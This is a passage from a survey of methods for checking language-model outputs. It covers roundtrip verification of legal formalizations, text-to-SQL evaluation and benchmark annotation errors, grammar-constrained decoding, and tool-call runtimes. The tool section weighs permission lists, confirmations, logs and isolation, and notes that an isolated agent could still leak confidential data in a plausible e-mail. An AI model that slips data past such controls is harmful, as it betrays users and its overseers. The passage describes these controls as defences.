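When a problem isn't guaranteed to have a single right answer, a system can check a translation by comparing it with a second one made from it. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's wildlife code. A model translates a rule into a formula and the formula back into English. It then translates that English into a second formula without access to the original rule. Z3 looks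 for a situation in which the two formulas give different results, and if there is none, they are equivalent.

At first, the two formulas matched for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the code. When they did not match, a model judged which of the three translations had gone wrong, and the system redid only that translation and any that followed it. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, this raised the share of matches to about 85% in both codes. GPT-5.2 diagnosed its own errors poorly, attributing them to the first translation in 83% of attempts on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the share of matches rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

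A match is evidence of fidelity, but not strong evidence. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small, separately trained language model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. Across all their experiments, it classified the two as contradictory or unrelated for 16.2% of the rules that passed and 28.7% of those that failed. These rates are rough because the model is unreliable on legal text.

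The round trip detects mistakes that the model does not repeat, such as changing "and" to "or" or reversing an exception. It misses anything the first translation leaves out. If the model drops the condition from the club's rule, the formula translates back into English as "Every member is admitted", the second formula matches the first, and the check passes. Anyone who compares that English sentence with the original rule can see what is missing, without reading any logic. However, *FormalRx* (2026), which sorts translation errors into 28 categories, warns that translating back can hide an error, so that a wrong formula appears to match its source.

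### Checking the meaning directly

The remaining approach compares the formula with the English itself. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a model to score how well a formula matches a problem, because formulas with different meanings can get the same verdict from a solver. In the club example, such a model could in principle give a lower score to the rule without the condition, even when the question is about Lee. It can address any type of error, including invented premises and wrong direction, but its scores are not guaranteed to be correct, because it is a trained model like the judge that accepted Max's adored design. Brunello and colleagues still consider checking meaning an open problem.

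CLOVER, a 2025 system, uses the solver Z3 to compare two candidate translations. If they are not equivalent, Z3 finds a concrete case where they differ, and a language model decides which translation handles it correctly. If one translation mentions paying and the other does not, the case would be a member like Dana, and the question would be whether the rule admits her. The method depends on at least one translation being right, and CLOVER scored 46.8% on the law school test with GPT-4o when it had no fallback. But the question is short and about people and payments, so a person could answer it as well as a model.

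Wang and colleagues propose something similar for contracts, though they have not tested it. When the solver returns "neutral", it would also find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the result, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. For the non-disclosure clause, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

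## Turning questions into database queries

Most organisations keep their records in relational databases, which store data in tables of rows and columns. People retrieve the data with queries in SQL (Structured Query Language), and anyone who cannot write SQL depends on someone who can. A text-to-SQL system uses a language model to translate a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. As with logic solvers, a designed system then runs what the model wrote, but the database returns a number or a table instead of a verdict.

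### What the model receives

The model usually receives the question and the schema (the list of tables and columns), because the records would not fit into a prompt. A schema can be hard to interpret. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, give the example of a column where `status=2` means "completed sale". They therefore add column descriptions, example values and statistics, such as the number of different values in a column.

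Schema linking, which means picking the right tables and columns, is hard in large databases. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports an average of 812 columns per database in one business benchmark. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. One stage cuts thousands of columns down to a list of candidates, and another writes several queries. A third repairs queries that produced an error, and a vote among the remaining queries decides the answer. As with solvers, the repair stage misses wrong queries that run without errors.

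Answering some questions also requires knowledge that is in neither the question nor the schema. BIRD, a widely used benchmark, supplies it as a written hint. BIRD's paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, gives as an example the rule that only an account's owner can take out a loan, which becomes the condition `account.type = 'OWNER'`. In 2023 ChatGPT answered 39.3% of the test questions correctly with hints and 26.8% without them. Outside a benchmark, somebody who knows the data has to write the hints.

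An SQL query describes the result a person wants and leaves the method to the database. The database may read the tables in whatever order is fastest, but for queries like the ones below, SQL's rules determine the answer.

### An order in two parcels

Suppose a shop has two tables. The table `orders` lists three orders:

| order_id | customer | value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 50 |
| 2 | Ben | 30 |
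| 3 | Cleo | 90 |

The table `parcels` lists what the shop has sent. Ana's order went out in two parcels, and Cleo's has not gone out yet:

| parcel_id | order_id |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 |
| 13 | 2 |

The manager wants to know the total value of the orders that the shop has shipped. A model could plausibly write a query with a join, which combines rows from two tables:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.value)
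FROM orders JOIN parcels ON parcels.order_id = orders.order_id;
```

The database pairs each order with each of its parcels, which gives this intermediate table:

| order_id | customer | value | parcel_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 50 | 11 |
| 1 | Ana | 50 | 12 |
| 2 | Ben | 30 | 13 |

Cleo's order drops out because it has no parcel. The database then adds up the `value` column and returns 130.

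The model could equally well write a query that checks each order against a list:

```sql
SELECT SUM(value) FROM orders
WHERE order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM parcels);
```

Here the database goes through the orders and keeps those whose number appears in `parcels`. Ana's order number appears there twice, but the database keeps her order once, so the total is 80.

The right answer is 80, but both queries run without an error and return a single number. The wrong answer, 130, looks plausible because it is less than 170, the total value of all three orders. With 40,000 orders, the manager could not check the sum in her head, and running the query again would give the same number. The same join would be correct for listing the parcels each customer should expect.

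### Matching the reference by luck

Researchers usually score text-to-SQL systems by execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a human-written reference query on the same database. Comparing the text of the queries would be too strict because, as with logical formulas, the same meaning can be written in different ways. Ideally, evaluators would establish that the two queries return the same result on every possible database with that schema, but no general algorithm can decide this.

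Testing on a single database can miss a wrong query. If Ana's order had gone out in one parcel, the join query would also have returned 80, and the benchmark would have counted it as correct. A model could also write `SUM(DISTINCT orders.value)` to fix the double counting. This adds each different value only once, so it also returns 80 on the tables above. But if the shop had also sent an order worth 30 to a fourth customer, Dan, the right total would be 110, and this query would still return 80 because Ben's and Dan's orders have the same value.

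In real benchmarks, too, a wrong query can return the right answer by luck. One BIRD question is about the driver with the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so the reference query would sort an 11-minute lap before a 2-minute lap because 1 comes before 2. The data happened not to expose this mistake, so Jin and Zhu added an invented driver with an 11-minute lap. They had to change the data in this way for six of the 100 BIRD questions they reviewed.

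*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such cases. Its verification engine looks for a database on which the model's query and the reference query give different results, much as CLOVER looks for a case that separates two logical formulas. The search covers only databases up to a limited size, so finding no difference is strong evidence that the queries always agree, but not proof.

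Execution accuracy can also count a correct query as wrong. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, point out that a request for "a list of customers" could reasonably return names, identification numbers or both, but most evaluations allow only one reference query. They add that implementations of the metric treat column sets, row order and empty results differently, so two published scores may not be comparable.

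### Scores in 2026

BIRD contains more than 12,000 pairs of questions and queries on 95 databases. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on it. According to Zhu and colleagues, the best score on its leaderboard rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports Google's own June figures of 80.04% for Gemini-SQL2, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's claim to first place probably refers to BIRD's separate ranking for single trained models, which excludes systems that combine several components.

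Spider 2.0 is meant to be closer to business use, with some queries longer than 100 lines. Lei (2025) reported in *Spider 2.0* that an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 91.2% on Spider 1.0. By the end of May 2026, the best system on the leaderboard for the Snowflake version, in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, had reached 90.31%, while an o1-preview agent stood at 23.58%. However, the lab has published the reference answers so that developers can evaluate their own systems. Developers could also tune systems to these answers, so the top scores are better treated as upper estimates.

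Zhu and colleagues claim to have passed the human level. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on questions that experts had checked, had it write 16 queries per question, and picked one from the largest group that returned the same result. This method got above the human score of 92.96% and cost 56 cents per question. But they used a test set whose reference answers experts had corrected, while the human score comes from the original BIRD. People could have lost points there for correct answers because the reference answer was wrong, so the comparison does not show that the model is better than they were.

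### Errors in the reference answers

Wrong reference answers are common. Jin and Zhu had an AI agent run test queries against the databases and flag suspicious examples in two benchmarks. Human SQL experts then judged every flagged example and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples from a BIRD subset (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 examples from Spider 2.0 (62.8%). The Spider 2.0 queries they checked date from August 2025, and the benchmark's developers updated them that October, so the current rate may differ.

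The most common cause, in 58% of the faulty examples in both benchmarks, was a misunderstanding of the data. In four Spider 2.0 queries, a join or a similar operation had multiplied rows and nobody had removed the duplicates, which is the same mistake as in the parcel example. Other errors were simpler:

- One BIRD question is about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used a column for "K-12", which includes kindergarten.
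- One Spider query swapped latitude and longitude, so it searched around the wrong place.
- Several BIRD queries worked out patients' ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which is wrong for anyone whose birthday is still to come.

Jin and Zhu also counted ambiguous questions as errors, and these made up 78 of the 263 errors in BIRD. This standard is strict but relevant to users, since an ambiguous question has no single right query.

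Two other audits also found many errors in reference answers. Zhu and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, found that 52.1% of the reference queries in a sample of about 2,500 from BIRD's training data were wrong. Alrashed and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, concluded that over two-thirds of a strong model's apparent failures on three benchmarks came from faulty reference answers. Wrong answers do more damage in training data than in a test, because reinforcement learning rewards the model for repeating the mistake.

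Corrections can also change which system ranks first. Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and tested 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the system that had been first fell to seventh. One system, SFT CodeS-15B, dropped from 56% to 52%. It had left out the same keyword as the annotators in two counting queries, so it had been scored as correct against the original answers. The original and corrected rankings were only weakly correlated (0.32, where 1 would mean the same order). With 100 questions, a gap of a few points between two systems could be chance, but CHESS's 19-point rise is too large for that.

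### Checking a query without knowing SQL

A common way to help a user check a query is to translate it back into ordinary language, as in the round-trip check on legal rules. A careful translation of the join query would be "For every parcel, take the value of its order, and add these values up", and a manager who knows that some orders fill two parcels could see that the query counts those orders twice. A looser translation, "the total value of orders that have parcels", would match her question and hide the error.

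Alrashed and colleagues measured how well a language model does this check by itself. One copy of the model translated the query back into a question without seeing the original, and another compared the two questions. They also tested two other checks. In one, the model judged the SQL directly. In the other, it made up a small database, worked out what the answer should be, and compared this with what the query returned. The wrong queries in the test were real mistakes by a strong text-to-SQL system, so they were hard to detect.

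| Check | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the SQL directly | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Translation back into a question | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Run on invented data | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% |

Faulty reference answers distort these figures, because the researchers used execution accuracy to decide which queries were correct. After checking a sample, they estimated that the invented-data check rejects 8.6% of truly correct queries, not 16.9%. Even when all three checks had to agree, more than a third of the queries labelled wrong passed. Alrashed and colleagues propose that a system should decline to answer when a query fails the checks. This reduces the number of errors that users don't know about, but leaves some good questions unanswered.

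Other researchers have designed displays that help people understand queries and their answers. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) highlights the table cells that a query used and adds a description in plain language. In its user study, people understood queries better with the highlighting and description together than with the description alone. *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (2020) describes a system that adds to each answer a sentence built from the records behind it. In the parcel example, such a display could show the manager the intermediate table, where Ana's order appears twice. That works with three rows, but with 40,000 the manager would have to know what to look for.

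*SQLucid* (2024) presents a query as a series of steps in ordinary language. Users can correct the query by editing, adding or deleting steps, without touching the SQL. This would let non-programmers both read and edit a query, provided each step is described accurately.

User studies give little reason to expect large gains in speed or accuracy. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared two groups of people who knew SQL, working on the same data. One group wrote queries by hand, and the other used a language model that proposed tables and wrote a query they could edit. The group with the model did not produce more right answers per hour, but they spent less effort finding their way around the schema and more checking whether the query matched what they meant. A manager who doesn't know SQL has to make the same check but is less able to read the query. The paper also cites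 an earlier controlled study in which interactive tools for repairing generated SQL did not make people significantly faster or more accurate than editing the query directly.

Clarifying questions may suit her better. One BIRD question is about a "doctor's diagnosis", which could come from either the patients table or the examinations table. The model could ask which she means, and she could answer without knowing any SQL. It could also ask whether an order in two parcels should count once. But the model has to notice the ambiguity first, and one that writes the join query probably has not. *BIRD-INTERACT*, a successor to BIRD, tests systems on unclear requests, execution errors and requirements that change during a conversation. GPT-5, released in 2025, completed 8.67% of the tasks in one of its two settings and 17.00% in the other. Newer models may well do better, but these scores are far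 below those for single, fully specified questions.

### What the database enforces

The database guarantees some things whatever the model writes. It runs a query exactly as written, and it rejects one that names a table or column that does not exist. An administrator can also restrict the account that runs the model's queries to reading certain tables. If the model then writes a query that deletes old orders, the database rejects it.

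How well a database's permissions protect its data depends on which account the system uses. If the system connects through one account with access to everything, an employee could use the model to obtain colleagues' salaries that her own account would not let her see. The administrator therefore has to make sure that each query runs with the permissions of the person who asked.

Database permissions can't distinguish the query that returns 130 from the one that returns 80, because both read the same two tables and change nothing. The database runs both exactly as written. Someone who knows the data can make the mistake less likely by defining a view (a stored query that behaves like a table) that lists each shipped order once. The model then only has to add up one column, and a person has already decided what counts as a shipped order. The model could still join the original tables instead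 of using the view, unless the administrator withholds access to them.

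## Forcing the output into a grammar

In constrained decoding, separate software blocks every token that would break a given grammar, a set of rules for well-formed text, while the model is writing. The finished output therefore has the right form, and no repair stage has to fix missing brackets. Without this constraint, a model can write a query that breaks the rules of SQL, and the database rejects it only after it is written.

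Developers use the method mostly for JSON, a text format for records with named fields. Without it, a model may add a sentence before the record, leave out a field, or write a price as text when the receiving program expects a number.

### How the mask works

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, describe the method as a small change to ordinary text generation. Three steps come between the model's probabilities and the choice of a token:

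1. A parser, a program that tracks how far the text has got through the grammar, works out which tokens may follow.
2. The software sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, which engineers call masking.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.

As a formula, the new probability of a permitted token *t* is

*q*(*t* | *s*) = *p*(*t* | *s*) / *Z*(*s*),

and every other token gets 0. Here *s* is the text so far, including the prompt, *p* is the model's own probability, and *Z*(*s*) is the total probability of all permitted tokens. The model's weights stay the same, and the parser and mask are designed components.

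The first step has to be fast because the vocabulary is large, with 50,257 tokens in Willard and Louf's test. They convert a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and rules for which character leads from one state to another.

Their example is a pattern for decimal numbers, with a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the mask blocks only `A`. If the model picks `.2`, the number has its decimal point, and the machine moves to a state where only `42` and `1` can follow. If the model picks `1`, all four tokens other than `A` remain possible. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a token valid if it leads to a live state, one from which the machine can still reach a complete match. The software can compute the valid tokens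 for each state before generation starts, then look them up as the model writes.

A JSON schema lists the fields of a record, their types and sometimes their permitted values. *SGLang* (2023) explains that a regular expression can represent such a schema, so the schema can be converted to a finite-state machine in the same way. A finite-state machine cannot track brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so for programming languages and full JSON, Willard and Louf add a stack, which records what is still open. Later engines such as XGrammar refine this method. XGrammar compiles a grammar into a machine that has a stack and works on bytes instead of tokens.

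*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that a mask makes a token impossible, while prompting and further training only make it more or less likely. But this guarantee depends on a correct engine, and *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs. A length limit can also stop the model before it finishes a record.

Even an engine that enforces the grammar perfectly does not make the content true. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small early model, what year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, it wrote "about 1895", placed the birth near Paris and rambled on. With a pattern that permitted only a year beginning with 19, it wrote 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

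### Approve or deny

Suppose an insurer has a model process claims, and the schema has one field, `decision`, which permits only "approve" or "deny". One claim has no receipt. If each word is a single token, the probabilities might be as follows:

| Next word | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| unclear | 0.7 | 0 |
| approve | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| deny | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The permitted words have a total probability of 0.3, so rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the probability of "approve" from 0.2 to 0.67. If the system always takes the most probable token, it approves the claim every time. Its output, `{"decision": "approve"}`, is the same as for a claim that the model rated 99% likely to deserve approval.

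Without the mask, the model would probably have written "unclear". The payment software would have rejected it, and someone would have had to look at the claim. With the mask, the software may accept a wrong answer without anyone noticing.

The simplest repair is to add "unclear" to the permitted values and send those claims to a person. The insurer could also store *Z*, which is 0.3 here, next to each decision. A low value means the model put most of its probability on outputs the schema excludes. This does not always indicate doubt, since the model may only have been about to write "Approved" with a capital letter.

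### One token at a time

For texts longer than one word, masking can give very different results from taking the model's probabilities for whole texts, discarding the invalid texts and rescaling the rest. The second procedure gives the probabilities of what the model would have written if it had kept to the grammar from the start. For a single word, the two procedures give the same result.

Suppose the insurer now requires a reason for every refusal, but the schema lists only one, so the valid texts are "approve" and "deny fraud". The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to refusal and 0.4 to approval. If it refuses, it assigns 0.9 to "late" as the reason and 0.1 to "fraud".

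| Text | Model's probability | Whole texts rescaled | Token-by-token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| deny late | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| deny fraud | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

At the first step, the mask permits both "approve" and "deny", so it changes nothing. Once the model has written "deny", the mask permits only "fraud". The customer is therefore accused of fraud in 60% of cases, although the model gave that text a probability of 6%.

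The mask checks whether a text can still be completed, but *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that it ignores how probable those completions are under the model. An exact method would weight each token by the probability that the model goes on to produce a valid text, but this is generally impractical because there are too many continuations to add up. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a common type of fast engine samples from the token-by-token distribution, although users tend to assume that it samples from the model's distribution over whole texts, limited to valid texts and rescaled. Researchers have developed several approximations, most of which draw and reweight many samples.

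### Whether the format costs accuracy

Researchers also disagree about whether constrained decoding makes models worse at solving problems. The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks. It compared free text with an instruction to use a format, with "JSON mode" (a setting that enforces valid JSON), and with a free answer that a second request converts into the format. Scores on reasoning tasks were lower with format restrictions than with free text, and stricter formats generally lowered them more.

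Some of the largest losses had causes other than masking. Prompt instructions alone lowered GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, from 76.0% in free text to 74.7% when asked for JSON and 49.3% when the prompt also prescribed a schema. In JSON mode, on a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 put the `answer` field before the `reason` field in every reply, so it answered before writing any reasoning. Codex also lost most of its accuracy in the PAL experiments when it answered before reasoning.

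On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggest that it helps by restricting the possible answers. In a later test, GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K with an enforced schema and 94.6% in free text. On the last-letter task, it scored 86.1% with the schema and 83.1% in free text. These differences were no larger than the variation between prompts.

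*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by running the same prompts with and without a mask. The study tested six models with public weights on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in four formats. On average, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant loss, and in 36 of these the loss was already present without the mask.

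Researchers found that 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free-form answers. Answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when the format changed their length the most, whether or not a mask enforced the format. This suggests that models write out less of their reasoning when asked for JSON.

Masking had some large effects that don't show in the averages. SmolLM3, the smallest model, lost 11.9 points on mathematics in JSON without the mask and 22.8 with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, one of four commercial models in the study, did well in JSON, but its score on mathematics fell by 59 points when the researchers enforced an XML grammar. The model had started filling the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Apart from that drop, the three newer commercial models lost little or nothing from formatting.

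Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the cost comes mainly from enforcement. He gave three models 200 GSM8K problems, with five random seeds each:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
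| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

The gpt-oss result is noisy. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because he had left its reasoning mode on and a length limit cut off most answers. He found the mistake because the model normally solves about 92% of these problems. Enforcement slowed generation only slightly, by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking does no harm when the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof assumes the reasoning is already written and considers only the final answer. The mask divides the probability of a permitted answer by the value of *Z* at each step. *Z* is never greater than 1, so the probability of the right answer cannot fall.

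The proof assumes that the grammar permits the right answer. In the insurance example, masking raises the probability of "approve" from 0.2 to 0.67, which helps if that is the right answer. But if "unclear" is right, masking lowers its probability from 0.7 to 0 because the grammar does not permit it. The proof also does not cover a grammar that interferes with the reasoning before the answer.

In experiments with eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding whenever the prompt and format were the same. In one test, six Qwen models reasoned freely about the last-letter task and a second model converted each answer to JSON. Constraining that second step raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points. Most of the improvement in the study came from rules about content, such as requiring exactly four letters when the question contains four words. Forcing models to begin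 with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics, but one model lost 6.6% on competition problems.

### Why the studies disagree

Lee and colleagues and Verma found similar effects on Qwen3-8B. Masking lowered its score by about 2 points on average in the first study and 1.2 in the second. Verma's dramatic figure comes from Llama-3.1-8B, an older model that Lee and colleagues did not test. Newer models have probably had more training on JSON, so the mask has less to block. GPT-5.4 nano fits this explanation because it handled enforced JSON but not enforced XML.

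The grammar also determines where a model can reason. When a prompt asks for JSON without enforcing a grammar, a model can reason at length before writing the record. A grammar that applies from the first token prevents this unless the schema has a reasoning field before the answer. This may explain Llama's result, though Verma does not identify the cause. It would also explain why Nguyen and colleagues found no harm, since their formats always leave room for reasoning.

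The measured effect of masking also depends on how answers are scored. Lee and colleagues used other software to recover answers from malformed output, so bad JSON didn't lower a model's score and masking could add little. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the software could not extract it. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) applied both standards to the same outputs from three very small models. When right answers in broken JSON counted, a prompt alone scored 19.7% and an enforced schema 11.0%. When the output also had to be usable by software, the scores were 12.0% and 11.0%. Masking therefore lowered the score by 8.7 points under the first standard and 1 point under the second.

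The studies are therefore compatible. Masking does little harm when it blocks only tokens that the model would rarely choose, but it can do a lot of harm when it removes the space for reasoning or forces a format that the model handles badly. An average over models is weak evidence about a particular system, so Verma's advice to test the intended model with and without the intended grammar is sensible.

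### Reasoning first, grammar last

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the grammar only to the final answer. One way is to make two requests, so that the model first answers in ordinary text, without any mention of a format, and then converts its answer. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with a single formatted answer and worsened it in 2. The second request roughly doubles the number of tokens. Using a model's built-in reasoning mode instead improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11.

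The other way is to switch the mask on partway through a single reply. *CRANE* (2025) alternates between free reasoning and constrained expressions, and reports gains of up to 10 points over other methods on symbolic reasoning. It is hard to know when to switch. If an opening curly bracket switched the mask on, a mathematical set written in curly brackets would trigger it in the middle of an argument. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) call this premature triggering in *Thinking Before Constraining*. The same group's later work uses the token that would normally end the reply as the signal, so the model finishes reasoning before the grammar makes it add a record.

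Applying the grammar mask only after the model's reasoning fails if the model never finishes. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) used this method with models that copied a text and marked parts of it, such as people's names. The output lacked the guaranteed form in 0.022% of 255,312 cases, and in each of these the model had run out of tokens or never closed its reasoning.

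Separating the stages does not always preserve accuracy either. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. The model solved 63.2% of a set of competition problems in free text, but only 51.2% when a grammar applied to the answer alone. When a second model converted the free-text answers into the required format, the score was 62.6%. Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking the answer cannot by itself make a permitted right answer less likely, so something else must also have changed. Perhaps the model usually finished its working in the visible answer, where the grammar left no room for it.

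Letting the model reason freely before it answers would not solve the insurer's problem. The model might discuss the missing receipt and conclude that the claim is unclear, and the grammar would still force it to choose "approve" or "deny". The doubt would appear in the reasoning, but the payment software reads only the field containing that choice.

### What a grammar controls

A grammar controls the form of an artifact and the set of actions the model can request. If a schema lists only a tool for reading orders and a tool for drafting replies, the model cannot request one that deletes orders, whatever the prompt contains. A loose schema weakens this limit, because a `query` field that accepts any text also accepts a command to delete the table. A tighter grammar could permit only queries that read data, but it would still accept the shop's wrong query.

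The model still chooses among the permitted actions. In Ray's clearest experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. Every entry had a valid form with or without an enforced schema, but 91.5% were right with only a prompt and 48.0% with the schema. Almost all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became an entry with the right person, date, time and topic but a duration of 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

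The mask described above should not have had this effect, because if the model's preferred entries were already valid, there was nothing to block. The enforced grammar was probably narrower than the validity test (it may have fixed the field order or spacing, for instance), or the two runs differed in some other way. In either case, checking only the form of the output would have shown no change.

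Verma measured the same gap on a benchmark of tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema left their share of correct calls unchanged, at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100% but correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks the extra correct calls probably had the right content without enforcement, but in a form the software could not read.

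He also gave the models requests that none of the available tools suited, so the correct response was to call nothing. Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5% of these cases and Mistral-7B in 46.0%. A grammar that requires a call every time would reduce both figures to zero, just as the insurer's schema removed "unclear". If the grammar lets the model decline, the model still has to decide when to do so. Once it has issued a valid call, only the software that receives the call can refuse it.

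## Tool calls and what the runtime can refuse

Unlike a wrong database query, which leaves the shop's records unchanged, a wrong tool call can send money to the wrong customer. The tool runtime, the software that carries out tool calls, therefore needs rules for refusing requests as well as running them.

### From the list of functions to the result

Suppose Ana's order, worth 50, arrived damaged, and an employee asks an assistant to refund her. The request passes through five steps:

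1. The runtime puts a list of functions into the model's prompt, with a name, a description in ordinary language and the type of each argument. This shop's list contains `find_order`, `refund_order` and `draft_email`.
2. The model looks up the order and then writes a request, which at this point is only text:

```json
{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 1, "amount": 50}}
```

3. The runtime checks that the function exists and that the arguments have the right types. Constrained decoding can guarantee this in advance.
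4. The runtime applies the shop's rules, such as whether this employee may issue refunds and whether the amount exceeds the value of the order.
5. If the request passes, an ordinary function calls the payment system. The runtime adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes another request or a reply.

In their survey of tool use, Hu and colleagues trace this cycle to ReAct, a 2022 prompting method in which a model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the results. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for everything that surrounds the model in such a system, including the tools, memory, permission boundaries and logs.

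The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, is the common standard for connecting models to tools. The owner of a tool writes one server for it, and any assistant that follows the protocol can then list the tool's functions and call them. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and that December Anthropic transferred it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. The protocol standardises the form of the lists and calls, but the operator of each system still has to choose which calls to permit.

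If the model writes order 2 and an amount of 30, Ben gets the refund instead of Ana. The function exists, the types are right, and the amount matches the order, so the request passes all the checks.

### Limits outside the model

Like database permissions, the rules in step 4 apply whatever the model writes. The usual ones limit different kinds of damage:

| Control | Example in the shop | What still gets through |
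|---|---|---|
| Permission list | There is no function for deleting orders | A refund to the wrong customer |
| Read-only access | The assistant can look up customers but not change their details | A wrong answer based on the records |
| Spending limit | Refunds stop at 500 a day | Wrong refunds up to 500 |
| Confirmation | An employee approves refunds above 100 | Mistakes that the employee approves |
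| Logging | The runtime records every request and result | Any harm done before someone reads the log |
| Isolation | Generated code runs on a machine with no network connection | Mistakes in the files it can reach |

How precise these rules can be depends on the functions. `refund_order` has an amount field that the runtime can check against a limit. A function that runs any command on a computer has no such field, so the operator can do little more than allow it, forbid it or isolate the machine.

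Logs have a similar limit. An agent is a system in which a model calls tools over many steps. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, a log shows which function the agent called but not whether the call was necessary or consistent with the user's goal. A log would record Ben's refund accurately without showing whether it should have been made.

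Isolation does not control how an agent uses the access it has. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that an isolated system with permission to send e-mail can still send confidential data in a plausible message. They suggest requiring stronger confirmation for riskier actions. Reading would need no approval, changing the user's own files would need a quick approval if any of the data came from outside, and making a payment or sending an e-mail would need a stronger check. This is meant to reduce the number of requests, since people who get too many may approve them without reading them.

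### Code as the action

If a courier loses 40 parcels, an assistant that makes one call at a time has to write 40 refund requests. It could instead write a short program:

```python
for order in find_orders(status="lost"):
    refund_order(order.id, order.value)
```

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, call this approach CodeAct. They compared it with requests in JSON and in a fixed text format on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, in areas such as web browsing, finance and travel planning. Each of 17 models had at most ten turns per task. The best model, a version of GPT-4, had these results:

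| Form of the action | Tasks solved | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 74.4% | 5.5 |
| JSON | 52.4% | 7.6 |
| Fixed text format | 53.7% | 7.7 |

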